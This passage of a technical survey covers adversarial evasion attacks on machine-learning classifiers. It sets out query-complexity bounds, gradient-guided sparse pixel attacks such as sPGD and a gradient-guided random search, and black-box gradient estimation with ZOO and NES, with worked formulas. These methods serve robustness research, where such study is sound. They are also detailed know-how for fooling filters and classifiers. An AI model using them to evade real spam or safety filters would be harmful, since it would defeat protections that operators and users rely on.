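The table leaves out the 16.3% of naive Bayes runs and 27.6% of maximum entropy runs in which the algorithm never found a starting feature, so the medians describe only the runs that found one. When searching for that feature, the attacker could swap only words in the bodies of the two emails, and sometimes other features determined the label whichever words were swapped. Lowd and Meek expect that a different pair of emails would usually solve this. They also point out that they designed the algorithms to be easy to analyse, and that domain knowledge could considerably reduce the number of queries.

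### Evasion without mapping the boundary

The line searches measure a weight for every feature, although the attack on continuous features uses only one. Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues (2010) showed in *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* that the attacker does not need to measure these weights. Their method works on a much larger family of classifiers, those for which either the flagged or the unflagged inputs form a convex set. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. The family includes linear classifiers and anomaly detectors that flag everything outside a sphere.

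Suppose the flagged set is convex and the cost is linear, as before. The attacker picks a trial cost C and, for each of the D features, submits two inputs that change only that feature, one raising it and one lowering it, each at a cost of exactly C. Every input that costs C or less is a weighted average of these 2D inputs. If the classifier flags all 2D, then by convexity it flags every input that costs C or less, so the minimum cost must be higher than C. If it fails to flag at least one, the minimum is at most C. The attacker adjusts C and repeats the test, as in a binary search.

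Changing one feature is therefore optimal for every classifier with a convex flagged set, no matter how curved its boundary is. But the attacker has no weights for working out which feature is best.

If the binary search takes L steps, the attack needs at most 2D × L queries. With 1,000 features and a starting upper bound on the cost that is 1,024 times the lower bound, coming within 10% of the minimum takes 7 steps, or at most 14,000 queries. Nelson and colleagues also give a refinement that narrows the range along one feature for about √L steps before testing the others. The number of queries then grows in proportion to L + √L·D instead of L·D. At 7 steps, the refinement's guarantee is no better than the simple version's, but at 16 steps it needs at most about 18,000 queries instead of 32,000. They also prove that any method needs at least D or L queries, whichever is larger, to guarantee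 success, which is 1,000 in this example.

Reconstructing the boundary of a general convex set can take exponentially many queries. Evasion is easier because the attacker needs only one input that is nearly optimal for every classifier consistent with the answers so far, and can find it without learning the rest of the boundary.

The attack needs many more queries when the unflagged set is the convex one. The unflagged input closest to the attacker's original may then differ from it in several features, so testing single-feature changes isn't enough. The attacker instead samples the unflagged set with a random walk and repeatedly cuts away parts that can't contain a closer input. With D features, the number of queries grows as D⁵, ignoring logarithmic factors. For an MNIST digit with 784 features, D⁵ is about 3 × 10¹⁴, so a polynomial number of queries can still be impractical.

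The norm matters even more. If the flagged set is convex and cost is the l2 norm, Nelson and colleagues prove that any method needs at least

α^((D−2)/2) queries, where α = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1)

in the worst case. For 784 features and a solution that costs up to twice the minimum (ε = 1), α is 4/3 and the bound is about 7 × 10⁴⁸. The reason is geometric. The 2D single-feature inputs enclose the l1 region exactly, but enclosing an l2 ball closely takes exponentially many points. This is a worst case over all classifiers with a convex flagged set, and individual ones may be easy. For a linear classifier, the attacker can measure the weights as before and move in proportion to them.

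All these results assume that the attacker can submit any combination of feature values. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker has to submit an actual email and may struggle to write one with the desired features. The guarantees also don't extend to neural networks in general, because their decision regions aren't always convex.

### Lower bounds for trained classifiers

A lower bound on queries must hold for every possible attack, not just the known ones. In *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, Głuch and Urbanke (2020) looked for bounds that apply to classifiers produced by a given learning algorithm. They treat black-box and white-box access as two ends of a spectrum defined by the number of queries. As that number grows without limit, the attacker learns the classifier's function exactly.

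Their attacker first makes at most q label queries, then commits to a rule for changing every possible input by at most ε in the l2 norm. The rule's adversarial risk is the share of inputs that the classifier gets wrong after the rule changes them. The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attacker has at least a 99% chance, over the random choice of training set, of achieving at least half of the highest possible adversarial risk.

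This result counts the queries for the whole attack. The attacker makes them all in advance and gets no more for individual inputs, so the count isn't comparable with a median number of queries per image. Głuch and Urbanke had in mind attacks that train a surrogate model on the target model's answers and then craft inputs against the surrogate.

Głuch and Urbanke limit the attacker's queries but assume unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the data distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm. The attacker doesn't know the training set or any random choices made during training. Someone who knew these as well could rebuild the classifier without any queries.

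Their general bound is

query complexity ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / s)

where κ is the probability of failure that the definition allows (1% above), and s is the largest share of the possible trained classifiers on which any single rule succeeds. In words, if every fixed rule works on only a small share of the classifiers that training might produce, the attacker needs at least about as many queries as the number of times one must halve the whole to get down to that share.

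The proof is a counting argument. Each query has two possible answers, so q queries can lead the attacker to at most 2^q different rules. Each rule works on at most a share s of the classifiers, so together they work on at most a share 2^q × s. This share must be at least 1 − κ.

Because of the logarithm, the bound is small unless s is tiny. If no rule works on more than one classifier in a million, the bound is only 20 queries. For the bound to reach 1,000 queries, s would have to be around 10⁻³⁰¹.

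Głuch and Urbanke obtain larger bounds for two artificial tasks. In one, the data lie on two parallel line segments, one for each class, and a nearest-neighbour classifier gives each input the label of the closest training example. The decision boundary shifts with the exact positions of the training points, and each irregularity depends only on the points nearby, so finding one reveals almost nothing about the others. The number of queries the attacker needs therefore grows at least in proportion to m, the size of the training set. In this theorem, the attacker must reach a fraction of the highest possible risk that depends on the distance between the segments, instead of one half. Głuch and Urbanke conjecture that a similar bound holds in higher dimensions.

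On the same data, they expect a constant number of queries to be enough against an ordinary linear classifier, because the attacker can find two points on its boundary by binary search and draw the line through them. A support vector machine, which places the line as far as possible from both classes, has a query complexity of zero here because, with enough training data, no permitted change makes it misclassify anything. A low query complexity can therefore mean that a classifier is either trivial or impossible to attack.

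The other task is to classify points by which of two concentric spheres they lie on. The spheres are in d dimensions and have radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier is a quadratic network, which has one hidden layer that squares its inputs, and its decision boundary is an ellipsoid. In an earlier experiment with 500 dimensions and a million training examples, such a network had an estimated error rate of about 10⁻²⁰, but changes of size 0.18 were enough to make it misclassify about half of all inputs. Głuch and Urbanke argue that an attacker needs at least on the order of d queries. They prove this only for a simplified model, in which the network's errors form a single cap-shaped region facing a random direction, and conjecture that the real network is at least as hard to attack. Describing an ellipsoid takes about d² numbers, so they expect an attack with on the order of d² queries to succeed.

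They also prove a lower bound on query complexity that rises with accuracy. It requires that no input, including any that a permitted change can reach, has a probability of being misclassified across training sets greater than C times the error rate δ. If η is the highest possible adversarial risk, the bound is log₂(η / 3Cδ). Even with C = 1, an error rate of 10⁻²⁰ and an adversarial risk of one half, it guarantees only 64 queries.

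### A stricter definition

Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020), in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations*, define query complexity differently, for an attacker who receives a set of n inputs and has to find an adversarial example for every input that has one.

| | Głuch and Urbanke | Ashtiani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Success | At least half of the highest possible adversarial risk | An adversarial example for every input that has one |
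| Count | One total for the whole distribution | A function of the number of inputs |
| The attacker knows | The data distribution, the true labels and the learning algorithm | The inputs and the family of possible classifiers |
| The attack must work on | Classifiers from 99% of training sets | Every classifier in the family |

The two definitions can give opposite answers for linear classifiers in the plane. If the perturbation budget uses the l1 norm, the permitted changes form a diamond around the input. Ashtiani and colleagues show that querying the input and the diamond's four corners is enough to tell whether any permitted change alters the label. Nelson and colleagues used the same geometry. Under the l2 norm, the permitted changes form a disc, and no finite number of queries is always enough, because the decision boundary could cut off a sliver of the disc that contains no queried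 points.

So no attacker can meet the stricter definition under the l2 norm with a fixed number of queries per input, even though Głuch and Urbanke expect a constant total to be enough on their two line segments. This is because a perfect attacker has to get every borderline input right, while Głuch and Urbanke's attacker can miss some.

Ashtiani and colleagues also consider a tolerant test, which may answer either way if an input is safe within a radius of 1 but vulnerable within 1 + γ. The tester then needs to query only the corners of a regular polygon that fits between the two circles. With a tolerance of γ = 1%, 23 corners are enough, and the number grows in proportion to 1/√γ as γ shrinks.

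They use their definition to connect attacking with learning. Suppose a perfect attacker exists that queries only permitted changes to the given inputs, and the number of queries it makes grows only linearly with n. Then, for families of classifiers that satisfy a technical condition and contain a perfectly robust classifier, learning a robust classifier doesn't take many more training examples than learning an ordinary one. So if robust learning does take far more examples for such a family, no such attacker exists, and adversarial examples must be harder to find.

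### Newer bounds

*Bits Leaked per Query* (2025) extends these ideas to language models. It proves that the minimum number of queries for several attacks is inversely proportional to the information each reply reveals. This fits the counting argument above, in which each binary label reveals at most one bit.

*Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) counts the defender's queries. The defender's task is to learn a conjunction, a rule such as "flag the email if it contains A and B but not C", so that it withstands changes to ρ features. When inputs are uniformly distributed, a defender who can ask for the correct labels of points near the training examples needs at least on the order of 2^ρ such queries. Lowd and Meek showed that an attacker who has a flagged input and can query any point can learn a conjunction over n features exactly with n queries, by flipping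 each feature of that input in turn. The defender has only random examples and can query only points near them.

A large query count in a theorem may be sufficient for an attack without being necessary. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, calculate how many random patterns of plus and minus signs are enough for one of them to align roughly with the gradient. The number grows exponentially with the dimension. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 features, about 1.5 × 10¹³ patterns are enough, under their assumptions, for a 50% chance of even a weak alignment (a cosine similarity of 0.1). These patterns are blind guesses, and other attacks may need far fewer queries. Liu and colleagues note that recovering the signs of the largest 20–30% of the gradient's components is enough for success rates above 70% on CIFAR-10 and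 ImageNet.

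## Choosing features with the model's gradients

An attacker with white-box access can measure every feature's influence with a backward pass instead of queries. The attacker can use the resulting derivatives like the weights of a linear classifier, but they are valid only at the current input. The attack has to recompute them after each change, and they may be badly wrong for a large change.

### The best step under each norm

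Assume for now that the derivatives are accurate. Let g be the gradient of a loss, meaning a quantity that rises as the classifier does worse, such as the margin with its sign reversed. The attack then needs the change δ that makes g·δ as large as possible within the perturbation budget ε. Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, solve this for any norm of the form ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p) with p above 1:

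δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ) · (|gᵢ| / ‖g‖_q)^(1/(p−1)), where 1/p + 1/q = 1

The exponent 1/(p−1) controls how much the size of a derivative matters. For the l-infinity norm it is 0, so every feature with a nonzero derivative moves by the full ε and only the derivative's sign matters. For the l2 norm it is 1, so each feature moves in proportion to its derivative. As p approaches 1, the exponent grows without limit and the whole budget goes to the feature with the largest derivative. When all features have the same cost, this matches the linear case, where the best feature has the highest ratio of weight to cost.

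The formula doesn't cover the l0 norm, where only a feature's own range limits how far it can move. A pixel's predicted effect is therefore its derivative multiplied by how far it can move in the direction that helps the attack, and the attack changes the few pixels with the largest predicted effects.

This example uses the four-pixel image from the first section, with brightness values of 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.4 and a margin gradient of (0.1, −1.0, 0.5, 0.2). Each of the first three budgets below is the size of a change of 0.2 to every pixel, measured in its own norm. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017) uses this method to put different norms on a common scale.

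| Budget | Changes to pixels 1 to 4 | Predicted fall in margin |
|---|---|---|
| l-infinity, 0.2 | −0.2, +0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | 0.36 |
| l2, 0.4 | −0.04, +0.35, −0.18, −0.07 | 0.46 |
| l1, 0.8 | 0, +0.5, −0.3, 0 | 0.65 |
| l0, 1 pixel | 0, +0.5, 0, 0 | 0.50 |
| l0, 2 pixels | 0, +0.5, −0.8, 0 | 0.90 |

In the l1 row, pixel 2 reaches full brightness after a change of 0.5, so the rest of the budget goes to pixel 3. The l0 ranking also depends on how far each pixel can change. If pixel 2 had started at 0.7, brightening it fully would lower the margin by only 0.3. Pixel 3 would then rank first because it can lower the margin by 0.4, even though its derivative is half as large.

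The l-infinity step is the fast gradient sign method of Goodfellow and colleagues. It works because small changes to many features add up. In a linear model with n features and an average weight size of m, a step of ε per feature changes the score by ε × m × n. With 784 pixels, an average weight size of 0.1 and a change of 0.01 per pixel, the score moves by 0.78, while changing only one pixel of average weight would move it by 0.001. In their experiments, a single step of 0.25 per pixel made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of MNIST digits.

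For a neural network, the step is only approximately the best one. *Improved robustness to adversarial examples using Lipschitz regularization of the loss* (2018) proves that, for a smooth loss, the sign step and the proportional step fall short of the best possible change by an amount that shrinks with ε², so halving the budget cuts the shortfall to about a quarter. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) gives the exact condition for the best change, which has the same form as the formula above but uses the gradient at the altered input. The attacker doesn't know that gradient until after making the change, which is one reason to take several small steps and recompute the gradient after each, as PGD does.

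The success of the sign step doesn't prove that networks are nearly linear. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) splits a network's behaviour along a straight path into exactly linear pieces. The original inputs and their adversarial examples lay on different pieces, and the gradient-sign direction crossed more pieces than a random direction. But Carlini and Wagner found that the target class's logit rises almost in a straight line between an image and its adversarial version. Both findings can be true if the path crosses many pieces with similar slopes.

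### The saliency map

Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015), in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, used derivatives to select a few features instead of moving all of them. Their attack is targeted. For each feature i it needs two numbers: Tᵢ, the derivative of the target class's output, and Oᵢ, the sum of the derivatives of all the other classes' outputs. The adversarial saliency map scores each feature by how useful it would be to increase it:

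S(i) = 0 if Tᵢ < 0 or Oᵢ > 0, and S(i) = Tᵢ × |Oᵢ| otherwise

A feature scores well only if increasing it raises the model's output for the target class and lowers the combined output for the other classes. A second map, with the signs reversed, scores features by the effect of decreasing them.

Few pixels pass both tests, so the attack scores pairs, adding up the two pixels' derivatives before applying the formula. Pixels 1 and 2 below are Papernot and colleagues' own example, and pixel 3 is an invented one for comparison:

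| Pixels | T | O | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | −0.5 | −6 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | −3 | 6 |
| 1 and 2 | 4.5 | −5.9 | 26.55 |
| 1 and 3 | 7 | −2.9 | 20.3 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.5 | −9 | 13.5 |

Only pixel 3 is worth changing when each pixel is scored alone. But the best pair is the two pixels that failed individually, because each makes up for the other's small flaw.

The attack sets the best pair of pixels to full brightness and removes both from the search, so it never undoes a choice. It then recomputes the derivatives and repeats these steps until the network gives the target label or the attack reaches its limit. It takes derivatives of the logits because softmax produces extreme derivatives that make the map less accurate.

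Papernot and colleagues tried to make LeNet, an early image network, assign each of the nine wrong labels to each of 30,000 MNIST digits. When they brightened at most 14.5% of the pixels, 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts succeeded, and the successful ones changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784. Darkening pixels worked in only 64.7% of cases.

Scoring pairs is slow on larger images. An MNIST digit has about 307,000 pairs of pixels, while a 224 by 224 ImageNet photograph has about 1.26 billion. The original attack treats each colour channel of a pixel as a separate feature, which makes the number of pairs even larger.

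### Influence and what people notice

Papernot and colleagues adapted their saliency map from a tool for visualizing what a network responds to. The map measures how features affect one model's output, not how much they catch a person's eye, as the word "saliency" might suggest. Still, the features that affect the model are sometimes ones a person would notice. When the attack started from a blank image, the results for the labels 0, 2, 3 and 5 clearly resembled those digits, but the results for the other labels didn't resemble theirs. Lyu and colleagues magnified the l2 step tenfold and found that it had erased part of a 2 to make it look like a 7 and had extended a 3 towards an 8. The magnified changes still made little sense on their own.

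The clearest counterexample is a linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell 3s from 7s. For a linear model, the sign step is exactly the most damaging change within the l-infinity budget. At 0.25 per pixel, it raised the error rate from 1.6% to 99%, but the pattern it added had no recognizable connection with the difference between a 3 and a 7.

Papernot and colleagues also asked 349 online participants to classify digits. Participants correctly classified 95.3% of unaltered digits and about 90% of digits altered to fool the network, as long as no more than 14.29% of the pixels had changed. Above that level, accuracy fell to 71%.

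A pixel's influence also differs between models given the same image. Song and Jung (2026), in *Density Feedback Control for Transferability of Generative Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, ran four gradient-based sparse attacks on an ImageNet network, changing 10–13% of the pixels. The attacks fooled that network on at least 99.95% of images, but the best of them fooled five other convolutional networks on an average of only 20.27% of images. If these pixels had been important regardless of the model, the changes should have transferred far more often.

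### Sparse projected gradient descent

A sparse attack has to decide which pixels to change and what colour to give each one. Gradients are well suited to choosing colours but harder to use for choosing pixels, because the permitted changes don't form a convex set. For example, the average of two changes that each alter 20 pixels may alter 40. An early solution, PGD₀ from *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), takes an ordinary gradient step and then keeps only the permitted number of pixel changes. *σ-zero* (2024) replaces the count of changed pixels with a smooth approximation and looks for the smallest number needed to cause a misclassification.

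Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, instead split the perturbation into two parts and multiply them together. One part holds a colour change for every pixel. The other is a mask of ones and zeros that selects which pixels actually change. Each step of their attack, sPGD, updates both:

1. The colour changes move by a fixed amount in the direction of the gradient's sign.
2. Each pixel also has a continuous mask score, which moves along its own gradient. The k pixels with the highest scores get a one in the mask, where k is the number of pixels the attack may change.
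3. If the mask stays the same for three steps in a row and the attack still hasn't succeeded, the attack draws new mask scores at random.

The projected version updates colours only for the pixels currently in the mask. The unprojected version updates the colour of every pixel, so a pixel that enters the mask later may already have a useful colour. Neither version is better on every model.

Zhong and Liu combined the unprojected and projected versions with Sparse-RS, a black-box method that swaps pixels at random, to form sparse-AutoAttack (sAA). sAA runs the three attacks in that order, for up to 10,000 steps each, and passes on only the images that the classifier still gets right.

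The ensemble's black-box attack, Sparse-RS, turned out to be essential. Zhong and Liu used sPGD to adversarially train models on CIFAR-10, then attacked them with a limit of 20 changed pixels per image. One model, sAT, still classified 75.3% of test images correctly under the better version of sPGD, which has full access to the gradient, but only 36.2% under Sparse-RS, which ignores it. For a second model, sTRADES, the figures were 81.7% and 61.8%. On a model trained against l1 attacks, sPGD was stronger, reducing accuracy to 17.9%, compared with 25.0% under Sparse-RS.

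### Does a large gradient mean large influence?

A derivative describes the effect of a tiny change, but a sparse attack may make a large one, such as turning a pixel from black to white. Papernot and colleagues trained a toy network with two inputs to output 1 only when both are 1. When the first input is 1, raising the second from 0.37 to 0.43 lifts the output from 0.11 to 0.95. When the second input is near 0, the derivative with respect to it is small, so a ranking by derivative would miss it even though raising it to 1 changes the answer.

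*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) puts a limit on how wrong the prediction can be. Let g be the gradient of the margin for one pixel, v the change to its colour, C the number of colour channels, and λ the most that g can change per unit of change in the pixel. Then the true change in the margin, Δm, satisfies

|Δm − g·v| ≤ λC/2

This is because, when the pixel has moved a fraction t of the way from its old colour to the new one, its gradient differs from g by at most λ × t × |v|. Multiplying this by |v| and integrating over t from 0 to 1 gives an error of at most λ|v|²/2. No channel can change by more than 1, so |v|² is at most C.

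Suppose the gradient predicts that changing a grey pixel will lower the margin by 0.5. If λ is 0.4, the error is at most 0.2, so the margin falls by at least 0.3. If λ is 2, the error could be as large as 1, and the margin might rise by 0.5. Small steps are much safer because making the change 255 times smaller shrinks the predicted effect by the same factor but shrinks the limit on the error by a factor of about 65,000.

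The value of λ is unknown for real networks, and many networks aren't smooth enough for the bound to hold exactly. The 2026 work therefore measured the errors on 12 CIFAR-10 and five ImageNet models. It ran a search on each model, stopped before steps 100 and 1,000, and took images on which the attack hadn't yet succeeded. For each image, it compared the gradient's predictions with the true effects of adding each unchanged pixel and dropping each changed one. The table gives the rank correlations before step 1,000, where 1 means that the predicted order matched the true order, 0 that the two were unrelated, and −1 that the predicted order was reversed.

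| Models | Pixels to add | Pixels to drop |
|---|---|---|
| Four robust ImageNet models | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 |
| Standard ImageNet model | −0.17 | 0.43 |
| Nine robust CIFAR-10 models | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 |
| Standard CIFAR-10 model | 0.00 | 0.14 |
| sAT and sTRADES | −0.24 and −0.17 | −0.15 and −0.14 |

On the robust ImageNet models, the gradient barely helps in choosing which new pixel to change, but it helps considerably in choosing which changed pixel to restore. On one of these models, changing the 0.1% of pixels with the best predictions was supposed to lower the margin by an average of 0.079 per pixel, but it raised the margin by an average of 0.053. The images tested had survived up to 1,000 steps, so the gradient may be a better guide on easier ones.

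The signs are somewhat more reliable than the ranking. A colour pixel has eight extreme colours, in which each of its three channels is at its minimum or maximum, and the gradient's signs select one of them. That colour was the best of the eight in 26–36% of cases on the robust CIFAR-10 models and 15–23% on ImageNet, compared with 12.5% by chance. On sAT and sTRADES, the signs did no better than chance.

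The drop correlations also help explain why sPGD does well on some models and badly on others. Among the 12 CIFAR-10 models, the correlation was at least 0.36 on all five where sPGD beat Sparse-RS and at most 0.25 on the seven where it lost.

### Gradient-guided Random Search

The attack built on these measurements, Gradient-guided Random Search (GRS), uses the gradient to suggest changes and the true loss to judge them. It starts with k randomly chosen pixels in random colours. Each step then follows five rules:

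1. Draw some new pixels to add, favouring those with the largest predicted effect but following the ranking loosely.
2. Draw the same number of changed pixels to drop, favouring those that seem to contribute least and following this ranking more closely.
3. Give each new pixel the extreme colour that the gradient's signs favour, and spend no later steps adjusting it.
4. Run the new image through the model and keep the swap only if the true loss has improved.
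5. Don't propose any of these pixels again until the attack accepts a swap.

At first a step swaps 80% of the k pixels, and this share halves at set points during the run.

A temperature T determines how loosely the attack follows a ranking. The attack draws each pixel with a probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the number of standard deviations by which the pixel's score exceeds the average. At a temperature of 4, a pixel four standard deviations above the average is about 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as an average one. At a temperature of 1, it is about 55 times as likely. GRS uses 4 for adding pixels and 1 for dropping them, in line with how reliable each ranking is on ImageNet. Lowering the temperature for adding to 1 raised the share of images that stayed correctly classified from 7.4% to 13.0% on one ImageNet model and from 7.8% to 11.0% on another.

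The gradient stays the same until the attack accepts a swap, so without the fifth rule the attack would keep proposing the same few highly ranked pixels after they had failed.

The fourth rule protects the attack from a misleading gradient. sPGD moves to its next image whether or not the margin has fallen, so bad predictions can move it further from success. GRS discards a bad proposal and loses only that step. Its loose ranking also limits how often bad proposals occur. Suppose the scores follow a normal distribution and the helpful pixels score one standard deviation below average, so the gradient points the wrong way. At a temperature of 4, the chance of drawing a helpful pixel is still at least 75% of the chance under blind guessing. At a temperature of 1, this minimum drops to 22%.

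A toy calculation shows how much progress an attack can lose by accepting everything. An image has 1,024 pixels, 50 of which are helpful, and the attack succeeds once its 20 changed pixels include 10 helpful ones. The gradient carries no information about which they are. An attack that accepts every step can only hope that one of its sets happens to contain 10 helpful pixels. The chance per step is at most

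C(20, 10) × (50/1,024)¹⁰ ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸

so it needs about 70 million steps. Now let the attack swap one random pixel at a time and keep only the swaps that lower the margin. With j helpful pixels already in the set, the chance of gaining another is

(20 − j)/20 × (50 − j)/1,004

The attack takes about 20 steps on average to find the first helpful pixel, and about 45 to find the tenth after it has found the ninth. Finding all ten takes about 300 steps in total, because the attack keeps each helpful pixel it finds.

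The calculation assumes that the pixels' effects add up. This was nearly true in the measurements, where the summed effects of one addition and one removal had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the effect of the swap. The 70 million steps are not an estimate for sPGD on a typical model, whose gradients usually carry some information.

### How well it works

The evaluation compared GRS with sAA in 18 main settings: 13 on CIFAR-10 with 5, 10 or 20 pixels, and five on ImageNet with 50. GRS was within one percentage point of sAA or stronger in 17 of them. It was significantly stronger in eight and significantly weaker in one. If a forward pass counts as one unit of computation and a backward pass as two, GRS uses 3 units per step. The three members of sAA use up to 7 between them, although images on which the attack succeeds early need less. On CIFAR-10, GRS ran 3.7 to 5 times faster than the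 three members run in full.

The table shows the percentage of images that the classifier still got right, so lower numbers mean a stronger attack:

| Model | Pixels | Better sPGD run | Sparse-RS | sAA | GRS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, sTRADES | 20 | 80.5 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 58.0 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 trained against l2 attacks | 20 | 5.8 | 10.9 | 4.7 | 6.4 |
| ImageNet, robust XCiT | 50 | 30.5 | 40.3 | 28.4 | 26.4 |
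| ImageNet, standard ResNet-50 | 50 | 3.7 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.3 |

GRS lost in the setting shown in the second row, and also on the standard ImageNet model when the limit was 100 pixels. Its lead over Sparse-RS came with more computation, since both attacks ran for 10,000 steps and each GRS step takes three times as much.

GRS and sAA each break some images that the other misses. On the XCiT model, 26.4% of images survived GRS and 28.4% survived sAA, but only 23.4% survived both. Running both therefore gives the most cautious estimate of robustness, though GRS alone is a reasonable choice when computing time is short.

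Ranking the pixels only once works badly. The GreedyPixel attack orders pixels by their gradients on the original image and never revises the order. On the nine robust CIFAR-10 models, it left 48–69% of images correctly classified, compared with 3–12% for GRS.

The ablations, which change one part of the attack at a time, show that on these models checking each change against the true loss matters far more than ranking pixels by their gradients. Accepting every proposal had by far the largest effect on GRS, with 9.1 to 29.2 percentage points more images surviving the attack. Allowing repeated proposals raised the survival rate by 4.0 points on sTRADES and by 1.1 to 2.0 on three robust ImageNet models, but had little effect elsewhere. The remaining tests used an earlier version of the attack that does equally well on CIFAR-10. Choosing colours at random instead of by the gradient's signs raised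 the survival rate by 0.9 to 2.5 points, and choosing pixels uniformly at random instead of by their gradient ranking raised it by only 0.5 to 1.3.

The results on sTRADES remain partly unexplained. Both gradient rankings were inverted there, and the gradient's signs did no better than chance, yet GRS beat Sparse-RS by 3.4 points. Removing the gradient from the choice of pixels or colours weakened the attack. The gradient evidently contributes something over a whole run that measurements of one pixel at a time don't capture.

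## Finding influential features from scores alone

An attacker who sees a model's class scores but not its weights can't run a backward pass, but can change the input, query the model again and see how far the margin has moved. Score-based attacks all rely on such comparisons, but they differ in how many features they change between queries and how they use the results.

### One feature at a time

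The most direct method is to raise one feature slightly, lower it by the same amount and compare the two results. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, estimate each derivative this way:

∂f/∂xᵢ ≈ (f(x + heᵢ) − f(x − heᵢ)) / 2h

Here f is the loss, eᵢ is a change of 1 to feature i alone, and h is a small number (0.0001 in their experiments). Estimating each derivative takes two queries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so estimating the full gradient once takes 301,056 queries. A white-box attacker gets the same information from one backward pass.

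At each step, ZOO picks 128 features at random, estimates their derivatives with 256 queries and adjusts only those features, so it never computes a full gradient. Its loss uses log probabilities because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the probability, and a small increase in another class's probability would barely change a loss based on the raw values.

In untargeted attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, ZOO succeeded on every image. It has no fixed perturbation budget and looks for the smallest change that works. Its changes had an average l2 size of 1.50 on MNIST and 0.20 on CIFAR-10, compared with 1.48 and 0.18 for Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack. But the MNIST settings allowed up to nine runs per image, each with up to 3,000 steps, or 768,000 queries.

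### Random directions

An attacker can also change all the features at once. The NES method in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* adds a faint pattern of random noise to the image, then subtracts the same pattern, and compares the two scores. It repeats this with n patterns and combines the results:

ĝ = (1 / 2nσ) Σᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

F is the score the attack tries to raise, σ is a small number, and each uᵢ is a list of d independent draws from a standard normal distribution, where d is the number of features. The bracket measures how much pattern i helps, and the sum gives helpful patterns more weight. The estimate takes 2n queries, however many features the image has.

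Its accuracy does depend on d. The usual measure is the cosine similarity between ĝ and the true gradient g, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. For small σ, each bracket is close to 2σ(g·uᵢ), so ĝ is roughly the average of (g·uᵢ)uᵢ. Suppose g has length 1 and points along the first axis. The first component of ĝ is then the average of n squared normal draws, which is about 1. Each of the other d − 1 components is the average of n products of two independent draws, with mean 0 and variance 1/n. Together, these errors have a squared length of about d/n, so

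cosine similarity ≈ 1/√(1 + d/n) ≈ √(n/d) when n is much smaller than d

With 100 directions and 150,528 features, this is 0.026. Raising it to 0.5 would take about 50,000 directions, or 100,000 queries.

Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, argue that an attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance can't do much better than NES. They prove that least squares, a standard statistical method, is in a certain sense optimal for this problem, and that NES gives nearly the same answer when n is much smaller than d. Their bound on the difference is too loose to be useful at 100 queries. But the least-squares estimate is the projection of the gradient onto the directions tried, and its cosine similarity with the gradient is also about √(n/d).

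### Why a poor estimate can be enough

A step along an estimate with a cosine similarity of 0.026 has 2.6% of the effect of an equally long step along the true gradient. The attack can make up for this by taking many steps, because the errors in successive estimates are independent and partly cancel, while their components along the true gradient add up. If the gradient stayed the same for 100 steps, the sum of the estimates would be as accurate as one estimate from 10,000 directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.25.

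A rough estimate of the gradient's signs is also enough to cause an error on many images. Ilyas and colleagues tested this on 1,000 ImageNet images with a single l-infinity step of 0.05 per feature. They gave a random 20% of the features the correct sign and the rest a random sign, so about 60% of the signs were correct. The step caused an error on more than 60% of the images.

For comparison, 100 random directions would get only about 51% of the signs right if all the derivatives were similar in size, and reaching 60% would take about 9,700 directions. In practice, NES often needed far fewer. Using 100 queries per step against InceptionV3, it averaged 1,735 queries, or about 17 steps, on the images where it succeeded. It failed on 22.2% of images within a limit of 10,000 queries. Even the targeted NES attack's median of 11,550 queries was about 2% of the 536,406 that ZOO's method would need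 to estimate one full gradient of this network, which takes larger images.

### Searching over fewer numbers

By the square-root rule, reducing d should also save queries. When ZOO attacks InceptionV3, it searches for a pattern of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarges it to cover the image. This cuts the number of unknowns from 268,203 to 3,072. With at most 384,000 queries per image, the attack succeeded on 88.9% of 150 images. Its changes had an average l2 size of 1.20, about three times that of the white-box attack.

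A coarse grid may not contain any pattern that fools the classifier. The coarse search failed on one photograph of a bagel, so Chen and colleagues used that photograph for a harder test, with "grand piano" as the target label. They started with a 32 by 32 grid, then moved to 64 by 64 after 2,000 steps and to 128 by 128 after 10,000. On the finer grids, the attack concentrated on regions where it had already made large changes. It first succeeded at step 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. It needed 2,176 more steps when it didn't concentrate on those regions, and it failed within the limit of 20,000 steps when the grid wasn't gradually refined.

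Coarse grids work because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar derivatives. Ilyas and colleagues found that averaging a gradient over square tiles roughly preserved its direction. Tiles of 6 by 6 pixels reduce 150,528 unknowns to about 4,200, so an estimate from 100 random directions has a cosine similarity of 0.15 with the averaged gradient. If the averaged gradient had a similarity of 0.5 with the true one, the estimate's similarity with the true gradient would be 0.08, three times as high as the same 200 queries would give without tiles.

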